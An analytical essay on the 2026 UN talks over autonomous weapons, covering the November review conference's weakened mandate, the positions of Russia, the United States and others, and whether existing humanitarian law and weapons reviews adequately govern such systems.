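Suppose the truck-hunting drone kills a family. The commander had approved an attack on enemy transport in an area that scouts reported empty, the operator launched the drone as the manual required, and the developer can show that the software made no more errors than the army had agreed to accept. A prosecutor who must prove that one of them meant to kill civilians, or knew it would happen, may have no case. In the joint appeal of August 2026, which the ICRC published, Guterres and Spoljaric warned of a world in which "accountability is increasingly elusive".

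Russia replies that the official who orders the weapon's use is responsible for it. The ICRC does not dispute the principle, writing in its legal paper that humans decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision, though it leaves aside how to hold them to account. An army could also solve much of the problem by ordering that the commander be answerable for whatever the weapon does, much as navies hold a captain answerable for the ship. So responsibility need not disappear when a machine selects the target, and the fear of losing it does not by itself justify a ban.

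The argument does support more modest rules. The draft before the expert group in August required the operation of autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable, which the ICRC welcomed. Investigators could then reconstruct what the drone's camera recorded and why the software classified it as a target. Without such a record, they could not tell whether the commander was careless or the program was faulty, and it would be unfair to punish a commander for something nobody could have foreseen. The argument therefore supports the prohibition on unpredictable weapons quite well. It supports the prohibition on weapons that target people much less, because it is clear who sent such a weapon if it works as intended.

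### The 2026 deadline and the cost of waiting

In October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric asked governments to open negotiations on a binding instrument and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Governments had still not opened them by 25 August 2026, when Guterres and Spoljaric made a second appeal. This one asked for negotiations to begin "now" and gave no date for finishing. The original deadline was therefore out of reach when Postnikov gave his interview in October. The parties will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc.

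The second appeal called for urgent action, saying that the gap between what the technology can do and what the law restrains had widened since 2023 and that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots goes further, saying that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The UN's own news service was more cautious on the day of the appeal, when UNOG Newsroom's *Autonomous weapon controls* referred to "unconfirmed reports" that fully autonomous and AI-guided drones are in use.

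Some of this disagreement comes from how autonomous weapons are defined. When the ICRC calls them a present reality, it is counting mines and ships' guns that have been in service for decades. The unconfirmed reports concern a newer kind of drone. The ICRC says armies now use autonomous weapons against objects, and it bases its proposed ban on targeting people on that practice. There is good evidence that armies want more autonomy and are buying it, but less evidence that machines already select which people to kill.

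The ICRC's rules refer to what sets a weapon off and what its user can predict, neither of which depends on a particular kind of software. This partly addresses a possible argument for delay, that the technology is changing so quickly that rules written for today's drones may not cover later ones.

Another objection is that the debate has focused too much on a treaty. In the opinion piece *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that policymakers are stuck on whether to have one at all. When the ICRC (2021) first set out its position, it said that common policy standards and good practice guidance could complement new law. Stop Killer Robots, by contrast, would accept "nothing less" this year than a move to negotiate a binding instrument. Its impatience is understandable after twelve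 years of talks. But guidance could start to influence training and procurement while governments argue over a treaty, and it would do harm mainly if governments treated it as a substitute for one.

The case for acting early relies on precedent. CCW parties prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had used them widely. The ICRC counts this among the most successful weapons bans and says full compliance was possible because nobody had fielded the lasers. States first restricted landmines in 1980, found the rules too weak and tightened them in 1996. A large majority banned anti-personnel mines in 1997, but by then armies had laid millions of them, and some military powers still refuse to give them up before their rivals do.

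Blinding lasers were easy to renounce, however, because few armies depended on them. Autonomy is much more useful to a commander whose drones lose their radio link to jamming. The ICRC says armies have already fielded many kinds of autonomous weapon, so it is too late to ban the whole class before it comes into general use, as states did with the lasers. The precedent can apply only to weapons that are not yet widely used, chiefly those that hunt people or change their behaviour after launch, which the ICRC wants to prohibit.

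Waiting could make a ban on those weapons harder to enforce. A drone that looks for tanks may need little more than new software to look for people. Once armies had such software, a treaty would have to make them delete it, and inspectors could not check this by counting, as they can with stockpiled mines. If the reports of autonomous drones in battle prove correct and people are among the targets, landmines will be a closer precedent than blinding lasers. A late ban can still help. The ICRC says that the number of mine victims has fallen vastly since 1997, although several military powers never joined the mine ban treaty.

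## What other governments proposed, and how the November 2026 conference ended

Before the November conference, a narrow majority of CCW parties supported negotiating binding rules. When the expert group met in March 2026, more than 40 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's rolling text. By the end of that week there were more than 70, including a group of African states, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF). In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 of the 128 CCW parties among them. On 22 October, three days after Postnikov's interview, 50 states called for the conference to agree a strict negotiating mandate. They included France, Germany, Italy, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises the Guardian.

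Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave a higher figure. JURIST describes the same 98 more loosely, as states "supporting or open to negotiating" such an instrument. The looser description is probably safer, because several European governments showed that week that being open to a treaty can be far from wanting one. If all 98 were parties to the convention, they made up about three quarters of its members and would have won easily in a forum that decides by vote.

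### The proposals

Governments disagreed about how long the next round of work should take and whether its result should bind anyone.

| Sponsor | Time allowed | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | One year | Binding protocol |
| Peru | Two years | Binding protocol |
| Britain, France and Germany | Unclear from press reports | Left open while states negotiate |
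| United States | Five years | Non-binding |
| Russia | No deadline; Postnikov spoke of the 2027–2031 review cycle | No new restrictions for now |

The most demanding plan came from a group of seven states led by Ireland. They wanted a fixed-term expert group to negotiate over three sessions in 2027, 25 days in all, and bring a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting that year. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), only about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline, while a clear majority initially backed a mandate to negotiate a protocol by 2028, the period Peru proposed. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and followed the talks in more detail than most of the press.

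It is hard to judge whether one year would have been enough. According to Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. She dismissed the American request for five years. But the negotiators of both treaties worked outside the CCW and did not need the consent of governments that opposed the idea. Her experience is good evidence that willing states can draft a treaty quickly, but weaker evidence that a group could do so when Russia and the United States must approve every sentence.

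Britain, France and Germany tried to start negotiations without first agreeing whether the result would be binding. During the week, France called for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc, who draws on Politico's reporting.

These positions are hard to reconcile with the October call, which France and Germany had both joined. The Guardian lists them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that resisted a new law and argued for a non-binding agreement. Perhaps France and Germany had meant to promise only a serious negotiation, without committing to an outcome. Britain was more consistent, since it had not backed the Irish statement.

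### Why the military powers resisted

The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to the Reuters preview that The Moscow Times carried. The United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with that law, and at the conference it preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Voluntary norms suit a country with a large research programme because it can revise them when the technology changes without asking 127 other governments.

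The United States used to be more open to restrictions. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles to the expert group, with the word "prohibitions" in the title. The seven governments did not ask for a treaty, and their articles mostly applied existing law to autonomous weapons, but the articles did specify what a state must not do. By 2026 the United States had refused to sign the non-binding A Coruña declaration on military AI. In September, by Løvold's account, it helped Russia weaken the expert group's report. In October the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and in November American diplomats asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

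Israel publicly made the same argument as Washington, and it has a clear commercial interest. It has built and exported autonomous weapons for decades, the best known being the radar-hunting Harpy. A rule on where and for how long such weapons may search would affect products already on sale.

India attracted little attention during the week, though it has been one of the more sceptical large countries. In 2023 India, Russia, Belarus and Mali were the only states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. India argued that the subject belonged in the CCW, and it has regarded a binding instrument as premature. Russia's arguments are similar, but India abstained on the following year's resolution while Russia again voted against. India also has its own reason for caution, because it has long been wary of arms rules that favour countries with more advanced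 technology.

Unlike the other big military powers, China expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol, according to the Guardian, which also listed Iran in this group. But in a 2022 working paper for the expert group, China distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and defined the unacceptable kind very narrowly. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, operate with no human involvement at any stage, be impossible to switch off, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed its users' expectations.

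Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five features. A drone that hunts for soldiers by their shape would fall outside the definition if its operator could recall it. China could therefore sign a protocol based on its own definition that left most of the weapons that worry the Red Cross unrestricted. China's willingness still helped the treaty's supporters, because it weakened the idea that every major military power opposed them.

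Ukraine's position also showed that a country's need for drones did not determine its stance on a treaty. Ukraine depends on drones to hold its front line, yet the Guardian named it among the European and NATO-aligned states that supported a protocol or were willing to consider one. It may have hoped for rules that spared the weapons it uses, or calculated that it could side with Russia's opponents without consequences while Russia was blocking the result.

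### Washington and Moscow compared

Postnikov's claim that Washington "categorically rejects" all limits was right about binding rules but overstated American opposition to limits in general.

The Pentagon restricts itself through its directive on autonomy in weapons, which, as reissued in January 2023, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This limit is loose, and the United States can change it on its own. The United States also said during the conference that President Trump and President Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings that week. The American proposal was for guidelines, which would be pointless if they recommended no restraint.

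Like the United States, Russia accepts voluntary principles and national controls but refuses new obligations. The two governments were close on substance, and the contrast Postnikov drew between a categorical America and an open-minded Russia had largely disappeared by the end of the week. On the last night, Russia reportedly refused to accept the words "prohibitions and restrictions", even in a text whose legal force was undecided.

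Russia and the United States differed more in how they behaved. Diplomats inside the negotiations told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering and not working in good faith, while the American delegates were looking for a statement everyone could accept. The United States also objected to Russia's conditions on when observers could speak. One possible reason for the difference is that the United States wanted five years of talks on guidelines, which could not happen unless the conference agreed to a mandate, so it had some reason to be civil about other countries' proposals.

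### The dispute over observers

Trouble began the week before, when the parties to two CCW protocols, one on explosive remnants of war and the other on mines and booby traps, held their annual meetings in Geneva on 12 and 13 November. Both meetings ended without adopting an agenda, because Russia made its consent conditional on new limits for observers, Løvold (2026) reported on the eve of the conference in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*.

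Observers are organisations that may attend and speak but not take part in decisions. They include campaign groups and the European Union, which has attended since the first review conference in 1995. Russia complained about the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the war in Ukraine. A Russian representative accused it of having "continued to abuse its status as an observer". Russia demanded that observers speak only in a single slot at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole slot stop if any state party flagged a breach.

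Ireland, speaking as president of the EU Council, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other EU members objected that one delegation would take over the powers of the conference president. A British delegate said moving observers to the end of the day "implies that they have nothing to add". The objections were reasonable, because under Russia's terms one sentence about Ukraine from the EU could have prevented the Red Cross and every campaign group waiting after it from speaking.

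Russia's quarrel with the EU was evidently real and not just a pretext for delaying a treaty on autonomous weapons, since Russia also blocked the two earlier meetings, where nobody was proposing such a treaty. But Russia knew that the conference had only five days, and a government that wanted it to launch negotiations would not have used up the first day on a speaking order.

The Seventh Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session, as Arete News reported that evening in *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The CCW's practice requires consensus even on procedure, so the conference had no agreed agenda or rules of procedure. Delegates continued in informal meetings to get around the Russian veto.

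This saved the discussion of autonomous weapons but made it less open. Informal meetings were closed, and Russia succeeded in keeping out the EU and other observers. The EU's 27 members are all parties to the convention and could still speak for themselves, so exclusion reduced the EU's ability to speak as a bloc more than its influence. Governments outside the convention were worse off. Egypt signed the CCW but never ratified it, and on the final day its delegation shouted at the chair in protest at the exclusion of non-members.

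Guterres urged delegates in a video message towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). On Tuesday, Pakistan's delegation said the convention's credibility depended on one decision facing the conference. On Wednesday, the Red Cross warned in *Autonomous weapons* (ICRC, 2026) that states must act now to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Brazil's delegate told the meeting the same day that the weapons were already in use and that diplomats were late in writing rules for them.

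### How the text shrank

By Thursday evening, every operative part of the proposal for a protocol was in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that not everyone has accepted. The draft listed "consider and formulate", the old mandate's language, as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". Another heavily qualified sentence suggested that the new document would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary".

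On Friday afternoon, a new draft shown in the closed meeting proposed a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify the law, set out measures for implementing it and, "where appropriate", develop further rules. Løvold writes that nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was, since the CCW is itself a framework to which states attach protocols. But the word "protocol" preserved the presumption that the text would be binding.

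The conference was due to close at six that evening. Russia had spent much of the day raising objections and proposing small amendments, and at the deadline Russian and American delegates were huddled around Thöni, according to the Reuters report *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* in The Straits Times (2026). One diplomat saw positions converging, while another called them "very, very entrenched". Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said publicly that delegates could not leave empty-handed and that having no deal would be terrible for the world.

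Meyer's plea was sincere, but it probably weakened his side's bargaining position. Under a consensus rule, the states least worried about failure have the advantage, and one of the seven leading sponsors had just said that they were very worried about it. A Brazilian diplomat later confirmed to Politico that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland and others had softened their demands in the last hours because they feared getting nothing.

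The states that gave in might have held out longer. Russia also wanted the expert group to continue. Postnikov and Vorontsov had both asked for this, and the group would have lapsed without a new mandate. A collapse of the conference would also have strengthened the case for taking the subject to a forum where Russia has no veto. It is impossible to know whether Russia would have given way for these reasons, and the states that gave in risked losing a thirteen-year-old process.

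The concessions continued through the night. Løvold reports that the "framework protocol" first became a plain "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then lost that presumption. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a text under which states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but which no longer required anything binding. Russia still refused, reportedly objecting to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions".

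Delegates said privately that the Russians were acting in bad faith, because the head of their delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had sent no instructions allowing any negotiations. Negotiators can gain an advantage by claiming they have no authority to compromise. But the claim may have been true, since Vorontsov's statement on Monday had asked for a balanced mandate and left no opening for negotiations on new rules.

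By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone. The deal was public an hour later.

### What the mandate requires

The central phrase instructs states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. The expert group is to draft the instrument under international humanitarian law in 2027 and 2028 and report back in 2028. Once the draft is finished, the group is to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

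"Elaborate" has no fixed legal meaning, though Russia preferred it to "negotiate" because it sounds weaker. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and after several years of negotiation the committee produced a binding treaty. But that committee's mandate specified a convention, while the expert group's specifies only an instrument, which can mean a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines.

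In December 2021 the parties told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and to take existing protocols into account as an example, according to the group's report (United Nations, 2022). In November 2023 they told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", wording that a later document repeats (United Nations, 2025). The new mandate returns to the 2021 verb, "elaborate", but now applies it to a whole instrument. This is slow but real progress, because an instrument has to be a finished text that governments could adopt, while a list of elements can contain contradictory paragraphs.

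The reference to humanitarian law suits Russia and the United States, which would rather keep ethics and human rights out of the drafting. But it does not rule out new prohibitions, since the CCW's existing protocols are humanitarian law and one of them bans blinding lasers.

The phrase "by consensus" limits the result more, because any party can object to a sentence in the draft, then to the recommendation about its legal form, and again when the parties meet to adopt it. A state that opposes a binding protocol can block one by maintaining its objection until the two years run out, without persuading the other parties.

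Leaving the legal form until last will also affect the drafting. Suppose a delegation proposes a limit on how long a drone may search for a target. A government that expects only guidelines may accept a strict limit because it could ignore the limit in an emergency, while a government that fears a protocol will want many exceptions. Strong wording agreed in the expectation of guidelines could make it harder to get everyone to accept a protocol.

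The outcome is closest to the British, French and German proposal, but with a weaker verb. The United States got a text that may turn out to be non-binding, but in two years rather than five. Russia kept its veto and kept out the words it disliked, but had to accept a deadline and the promise of an instrument. The seven sponsors can point to the shorter timetable, but they secured neither a protocol nor a negotiation.

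### Who was responsible

Press accounts differ on who was to blame. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Guardian focuses on Russia's "uniquely obstructive stalling tactics" from the first day. A second Reuters report, in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, attributes the weakened outcome to Russian opposition but also names the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. JURIST names both the United States and Russia as the major powers that prevented a treaty mandate. An extract from the broadcaster Swissinfo, reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, singles out the United States among the opponents.

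Most of the disagreement disappears when procedure and substance are considered separately. On procedure, Russia caused the lost agenda and the exclusion of observers. The evidence for this is good because the opening dispute was public and several outlets reported it independently. On substance, Russia also seems to have forced the last two changes to the text, between two o'clock and half past three, but the evidence is weaker. It rests largely on Løvold's reconstruction of a closed meeting, and he hedges the crucial sentence with "reportedly".

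The majority had already given up the binding protocol by then, to satisfy Washington as well as Moscow, so Russia shares the responsibility for its loss. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted binding rules. Even if the Russian delegation had left on Thursday, the conference would still have included a government that had come to ask for five years of talks on optional guidelines.

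Consensus also makes this kind of blame hard to assign, because when one delegation objects loudly, others that dislike a text don't need to speak. Løvold reports no American objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" at two in the morning. The Americans may have been willing to accept the phrase, or they may equally have been content to let Russia object to it.

### How governments and campaigners reacted

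The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". It accurately described the mandate as an agreement to begin drafting an instrument aimed at regulating the use of autonomous weapons, and defended the compromise by saying that the need for consensus had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. As host of talks that had run through the night, Switzerland had some reason to judge the result generously. Its claim is still defensible when the new mandate is compared with the old one, but less so when it is compared with what three quarters of the parties may have wanted.

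The Red Cross regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument and renewed its call for one. It did not blame any particular government for the failure in its statement.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, took a position between them, speaking of a "significant achievement" but also of a glass half full or half empty, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. She wanted countries to start work on Monday and think about how to get the strongest possible instrument. An unnamed diplomat who had sat through the night told Reuters that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that it "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

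Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots criticised the "watered-down mandate", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, objected that states had agreed to go on talking for a fourteenth year. Some critics had already turned against the forum itself on Friday evening, while the text was still changing. Løvold told Reuters then that the draft looked designed to keep the talks trapped in a "dysfunctional consensus process for years to come". Meyer had pleaded for a compromise and got one, but he was also gloomy on Saturday, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" and that "diplomats are very slow".

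## Whether existing law is enough

Postnikov told Interfax that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that no further restrictions are justified today. Nearly every government accepts the first claim, but most CCW parties dispute the second. A law can cover a weapon without containing every rule needed to regulate it. Drivers, for example, have a general duty of care on every road, yet most countries also set speed limits because people disagree about what careful driving means.

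Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that the expert group was still divided in 2025 over which limits the law already imposes and whether states need more.

### What the law asks of a commander

The duty of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks and warships normally qualify by their nature. A hotel where troops are sleeping qualifies because of that use, and stops qualifying when they leave.

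A gunner can check these conditions for a particular hotel, but someone who launches an autonomous weapon cannot, because nobody knows yet which object will trigger the strike. The ICRC concludes that before activating the weapon, the user must judge every strike it could make anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. In its August working paper, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. If a weapon looks for buses of that shape, a strike may be lawful while the bus is carrying soldiers and unlawful an hour later, when it is back in civilian use.

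It is harder to judge whether a person is a lawful target than whether a bus is. According to the ICRC, a civilian who steals rifles from a base for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft. A camera would record much the same scene in both cases. Humanitarian law also forbids armies to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC thinks an army could break that rule by releasing a swarm of weapons that cannot recognise surrender, even if no officer ordered the killing of prisoners.

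The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack on a military objective if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage. Both the harm and the advantage depend on where and when the attack happens. Destroying a radar beside a crowded market could harm many more civilians than destroying the same radar in an empty field, and a commander whose weapon might strike it in either place must be satisfied that the attack would be proportionate even beside the market.

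The duty of precaution requires commanders to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose the weapon and method that will spare civilians most, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means only what is practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. But under the ICRC's strict reading, a commander cannot excuse a failure to stop an attack by saying the autonomous weapon acted too fast, if the army could have used a slower weapon with a person at the controls.

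Russia's claim would be fairly persuasive if every government accepted these readings, but the ICRC is not a court, and it acknowledges that states disagree about what the existing rules require. Even the meaning of "attack" is open to dispute. The ICRC treats each engagement of a person or object as a separate attack, which begins when somebody activates the weapon. Other lawyers could treat the whole flight as a single attack, or say that an attack begins only when the weapon selects a target. The definition affects which harms and advantages a commander has to weigh against each other.

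### An invented example with trucks

In a hypothetical example, an army launches a weapon over an area that contains 20 military trucks and 200 civilian ones. The software recognises 95% of the military trucks and mistakes 2% of the civilian trucks for military ones, so on average the weapon makes 19 correct strikes and 4 wrong ones. Its manufacturer can truthfully advertise that it leaves 98% of civilian trucks alone, but about one strike in six hits a civilian truck because there are so many more civilian trucks than military ones.

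Mud could raise the error to 10% by covering the markings and edges that distinguish the vehicles. Camouflage could have the same effect indirectly. If the enemy disguises its trucks as civilian ones, the army may loosen the software's matching to keep finding them, and the software will then accept more real civilian trucks. At a 10% error, the weapon makes 19 correct strikes and 20 wrong ones, so it hits civilian trucks more often than military ones.

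Even at 2%, the commander launched the weapon expecting some wrong strikes, knowing the test results and roughly how many civilian trucks were on the roads. Because the commander could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set the weapon off, the ICRC would call this an indiscriminate attack, which the duty of distinction forbids. A more lenient government might answer that all weapons sometimes hit the wrong thing and that the law requires only reasonable care. It might add that losing four civilian trucks is not excessive when the enemy loses nineteen.

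Comparing four with nineteen is a weak defence. Proportionality covers harm to civilians during an attack on a military target, and it does not make a civilian truck a military target. Adding up all 23 strikes also needs a justification. The ICRC accepts counting strikes together when they serve one finite operation, such as destroying several radars to disable an air-defence system. Without such a link, each strike has to be lawful by itself, and a strike on a civilian truck brings no military advantage.

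The argument from reasonable care is better, since no treaty sets a permissible error rate. It is much weaker if the army had a piloted drone that could have done the job with fewer mistakes, because the duty of precaution may then have required using it.

When the error is 10%, who is at fault depends on what people knew. A commander who launched after heavy rain, although the manual warned about mud, has broken the duties of distinction and precaution. If nobody had tested the software on muddy trucks, the commander may have acted reasonably on bad information, and the fault lies with the officials who approved the weapon, because mud is predictable in war. If a new kind of camouflage caused the error, there might be nobody at fault at the time of launch. But once an operator sees civilian trucks burning, the operator has a duty to call off the attack. If nobody can recall the weapon, the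 decision to use that kind of weapon is open to question.

Limits on the weapon's use would change these results in different ways.

| Conditions | Military trucks hit | Civilian trucks hit | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | 19 | 4 | 17% |
| Error raised to 10% | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| Half the area, same mix of trucks | 9.5 | 2 | 17% |
| No more than five strikes | 4.1 | 0.9 | 17% |
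| Same military trucks, only 10 civilian ones | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |

These are averages over many launches, and the row for five strikes assumes the weapon encounters trucks in random order. Halving the area or capping the strikes reduces the number of civilian trucks hit but not the share of wrong strikes. Keeping the weapon away from civilian traffic helps far more. A time limit helps mainly because less can change after launch. A commander can be fairly sure about mud and traffic for the next twenty minutes but not for the next two days. Switching the target from trucks to tanks would probably help as much as avoiding civilian traffic, because few civilian vehicles look like tanks.

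Existing law requires the commander to set a combination of limits that keeps the strikes lawful. It does not specify a maximum time, area or error rate, so two conscientious armies could choose very different limits.

### Reviews before a weapon enters service

An Article 36 review should catch problems such as mud before a commander faces them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) explains that reviewers check a new weapon against all the international law that binds their state. If the weapon's normal use would always be illegal, the state must not use it. If its use would be illegal only in some circumstances, the reviewers can attach conditions. For the truck-hunting weapon, they might forbid launches near civilian traffic or after rain.

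They can do this only if somebody has found out how rain affects the software. Buchan, a law professor at the University of Reading, gives several reasons why this is difficult with AI. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network produces a given result, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement". If most of the military trucks in the training photographs were clean and most of the civilian ones were dirty, the software might have learned to recognise clean trucks. It would then do well in tests with similar photographs but could misidentify trucks on a muddy road. An enemy can also change how things look to a sensor, for instance by making a school bus resemble a military transport. Software that keeps learning after release is even harder to assess, because the version in the field is no longer the one that the reviewers tested.

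The underlying problem, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* explains, is that reviewers have to foresee a weapon's effects in normal use, but AI's performance can be unreliable and hard to evaluate. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) points out that a review normally happens once, before use, whereas developers increasingly supply military AI as a service that they keep updating and retraining.

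Lawyers disagree about when an update to a weapon requires another review. The ICRC wants one whenever a change affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Buchan requires one only after a material change, so switching to a lighter airframe would not require one. Buchan also rejects the view of some states and scholars that reviews should continue throughout a weapon's life. If an update raised the error rate on civilian trucks from 2% to 3%, the ICRC's test would seem to require a new review, but under Buchan's test lawyers could still dispute whether the change was material.

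Reviews do little to reassure outsiders, because states usually keep them secret on grounds of national security, as Article 36 allows. More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. That estimate is old, and some governments may review weapons without announcing it, but Buchan still concludes that many parties probably do not meet their obligation. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol but do conduct reviews, though the United States says it does so as a matter of policy, not law.

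Russia can reasonably say that governments should carry out the weapons reviews they have already promised under Article 36 before they write new rules. But if only about one party in ten is known to carry out these reviews, Article 36 is a poor reason to think that existing safeguards are enough.

### Russia's obligations and its record

Article 36 binds Russia. The Soviet Union ratified the protocol on 29 September 1989, and it came into force for the country six months later, according to WIPO's *First Protocol of 1949 Geneva Conventions*.

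When the Soviet Union ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it declared that it accepted in advance the authority of the International Fact-Finding Commission, which investigates alleged serious violations of the law of war. Russia withdrew that declaration in October 2019, and the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (2019), which keeps the treaty's records, notified the other parties. Russia's other duties under the protocol did not change, but the commission now needs Russia's consent to investigate an allegation against Russian forces. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the withdrawal of the declaration* (2019) said the decision followed an analysis of experience.

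Two years later, Russia urged other states to withdraw the reservations they had made when ratifying the protocol. The advice was awkward because Russia had recently reduced outside scrutiny of its own army, but it was not strictly inconsistent, since a reservation reduces a state's obligations and the Soviet declaration had added to them.

Almost everything known about Russia's reviews comes from Russia. In the same 2021 paper, Russia said that it fully complies with Article 36 and has a "nationwide system" for monitoring compliance. It did not say who conducts the reviews, what they test or whether they have ever led it to reject a weapon. In 2025 Russia added that its administrative documents and military training programmes cover humanitarian law, including how that law applies to new weapons. These statements may be true, but outsiders cannot check them, and the same is true of many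 other countries' statements about their reviews.

Russia's position on testing is harder to defend than its secrecy. In its June paper on military AI, the Russian Federation (2026) called it inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the international discussion because it considers them subjective and not legal notions. Yet the same paper lists greater reliability as a way to keep human control. Reviewers also need these ideas, because a lawyer has little basis for approving a weapon if nobody can explain why its software picked out a truck or estimate how often it is wrong. Russia has a point that the words are vague, but states could define them.

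### Whether the law already requires human control

No humanitarian treaty expressly requires human control over autonomous weapons. The ICRC infers a requirement for human judgement from existing rules, which address people ("those who plan or decide upon an attack") and call for assessments that depend on context. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard human control and judgement as an implicit legal requirement. The United States regards them as useful guidance on obeying the law. In 2025 most states endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the endorsement did not settle whether existing law already requires such control and judgement.

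The difference would matter if someone built software that recognised military trucks almost perfectly. On the American view, an army could lawfully use it with very little human control if it had good reason to expect every strike to be lawful. On the Austrian view, too little human control could make the same use unlawful, even if every strike hit a military truck.

Russia has not clearly chosen between these views. It wants human control maintained but leaves the form to each state. If control is a legal duty, there must be a minimum that every state has to meet, and it is fair to ask Russia what that minimum is. If control is only national policy, a government can abandon it at any time, and existing law does not guarantee the control that Russia says is needed.

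The best defence of Russia's position is that human control is only a means of preventing unlawful strikes, so an army that reliably avoids them complies with the law however it does so. That would be convincing if commanders and reviewers could predict a weapon's strikes well. Where they cannot, a person who can intervene may be the only practical safeguard, and a rule requiring one adds to the existing ban on unlawful strikes.

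### Who is legally responsible

State responsibility is the simplest part of the law. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state at war is responsible for everything its armed forces do, including with autonomous weapons, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. A claimant does not normally have to prove criminal intent, so if the army never tested its software on muddy trucks, the state could be responsible even if no officer committed a crime.

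A legal claim still requires a violation. If the enemy invented camouflage that no reasonable army could have foreseen, the strikes on civilian trucks might break no rule, and the victims would have no claim. The law treats honest mistakes by soldiers the same way. Some people will find this unacceptable when a machine selected the target, but a state that wanted to compensate such victims would need a new rule.

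Criminal responsibility is narrower than the duty of distinction. Under the protocol, an indiscriminate attack is a war crime only if the attacker acted wilfully and knew that the attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. The commander who expected four wrong strikes may therefore have broken the duty without committing a crime.

Command responsibility applies further up the hierarchy. Gerald Mako's Lieber Institute article lists it among the rules that Russia considers sufficient, citing Articles 86 and 87 of the protocol. These require commanders to prevent and suppress violations by people under their command. A superior who has reason to expect a violation and does not take feasible steps to stop it can share responsibility. These rules would cover a general who lets officers keep launching truck-hunting weapons over busy roads.

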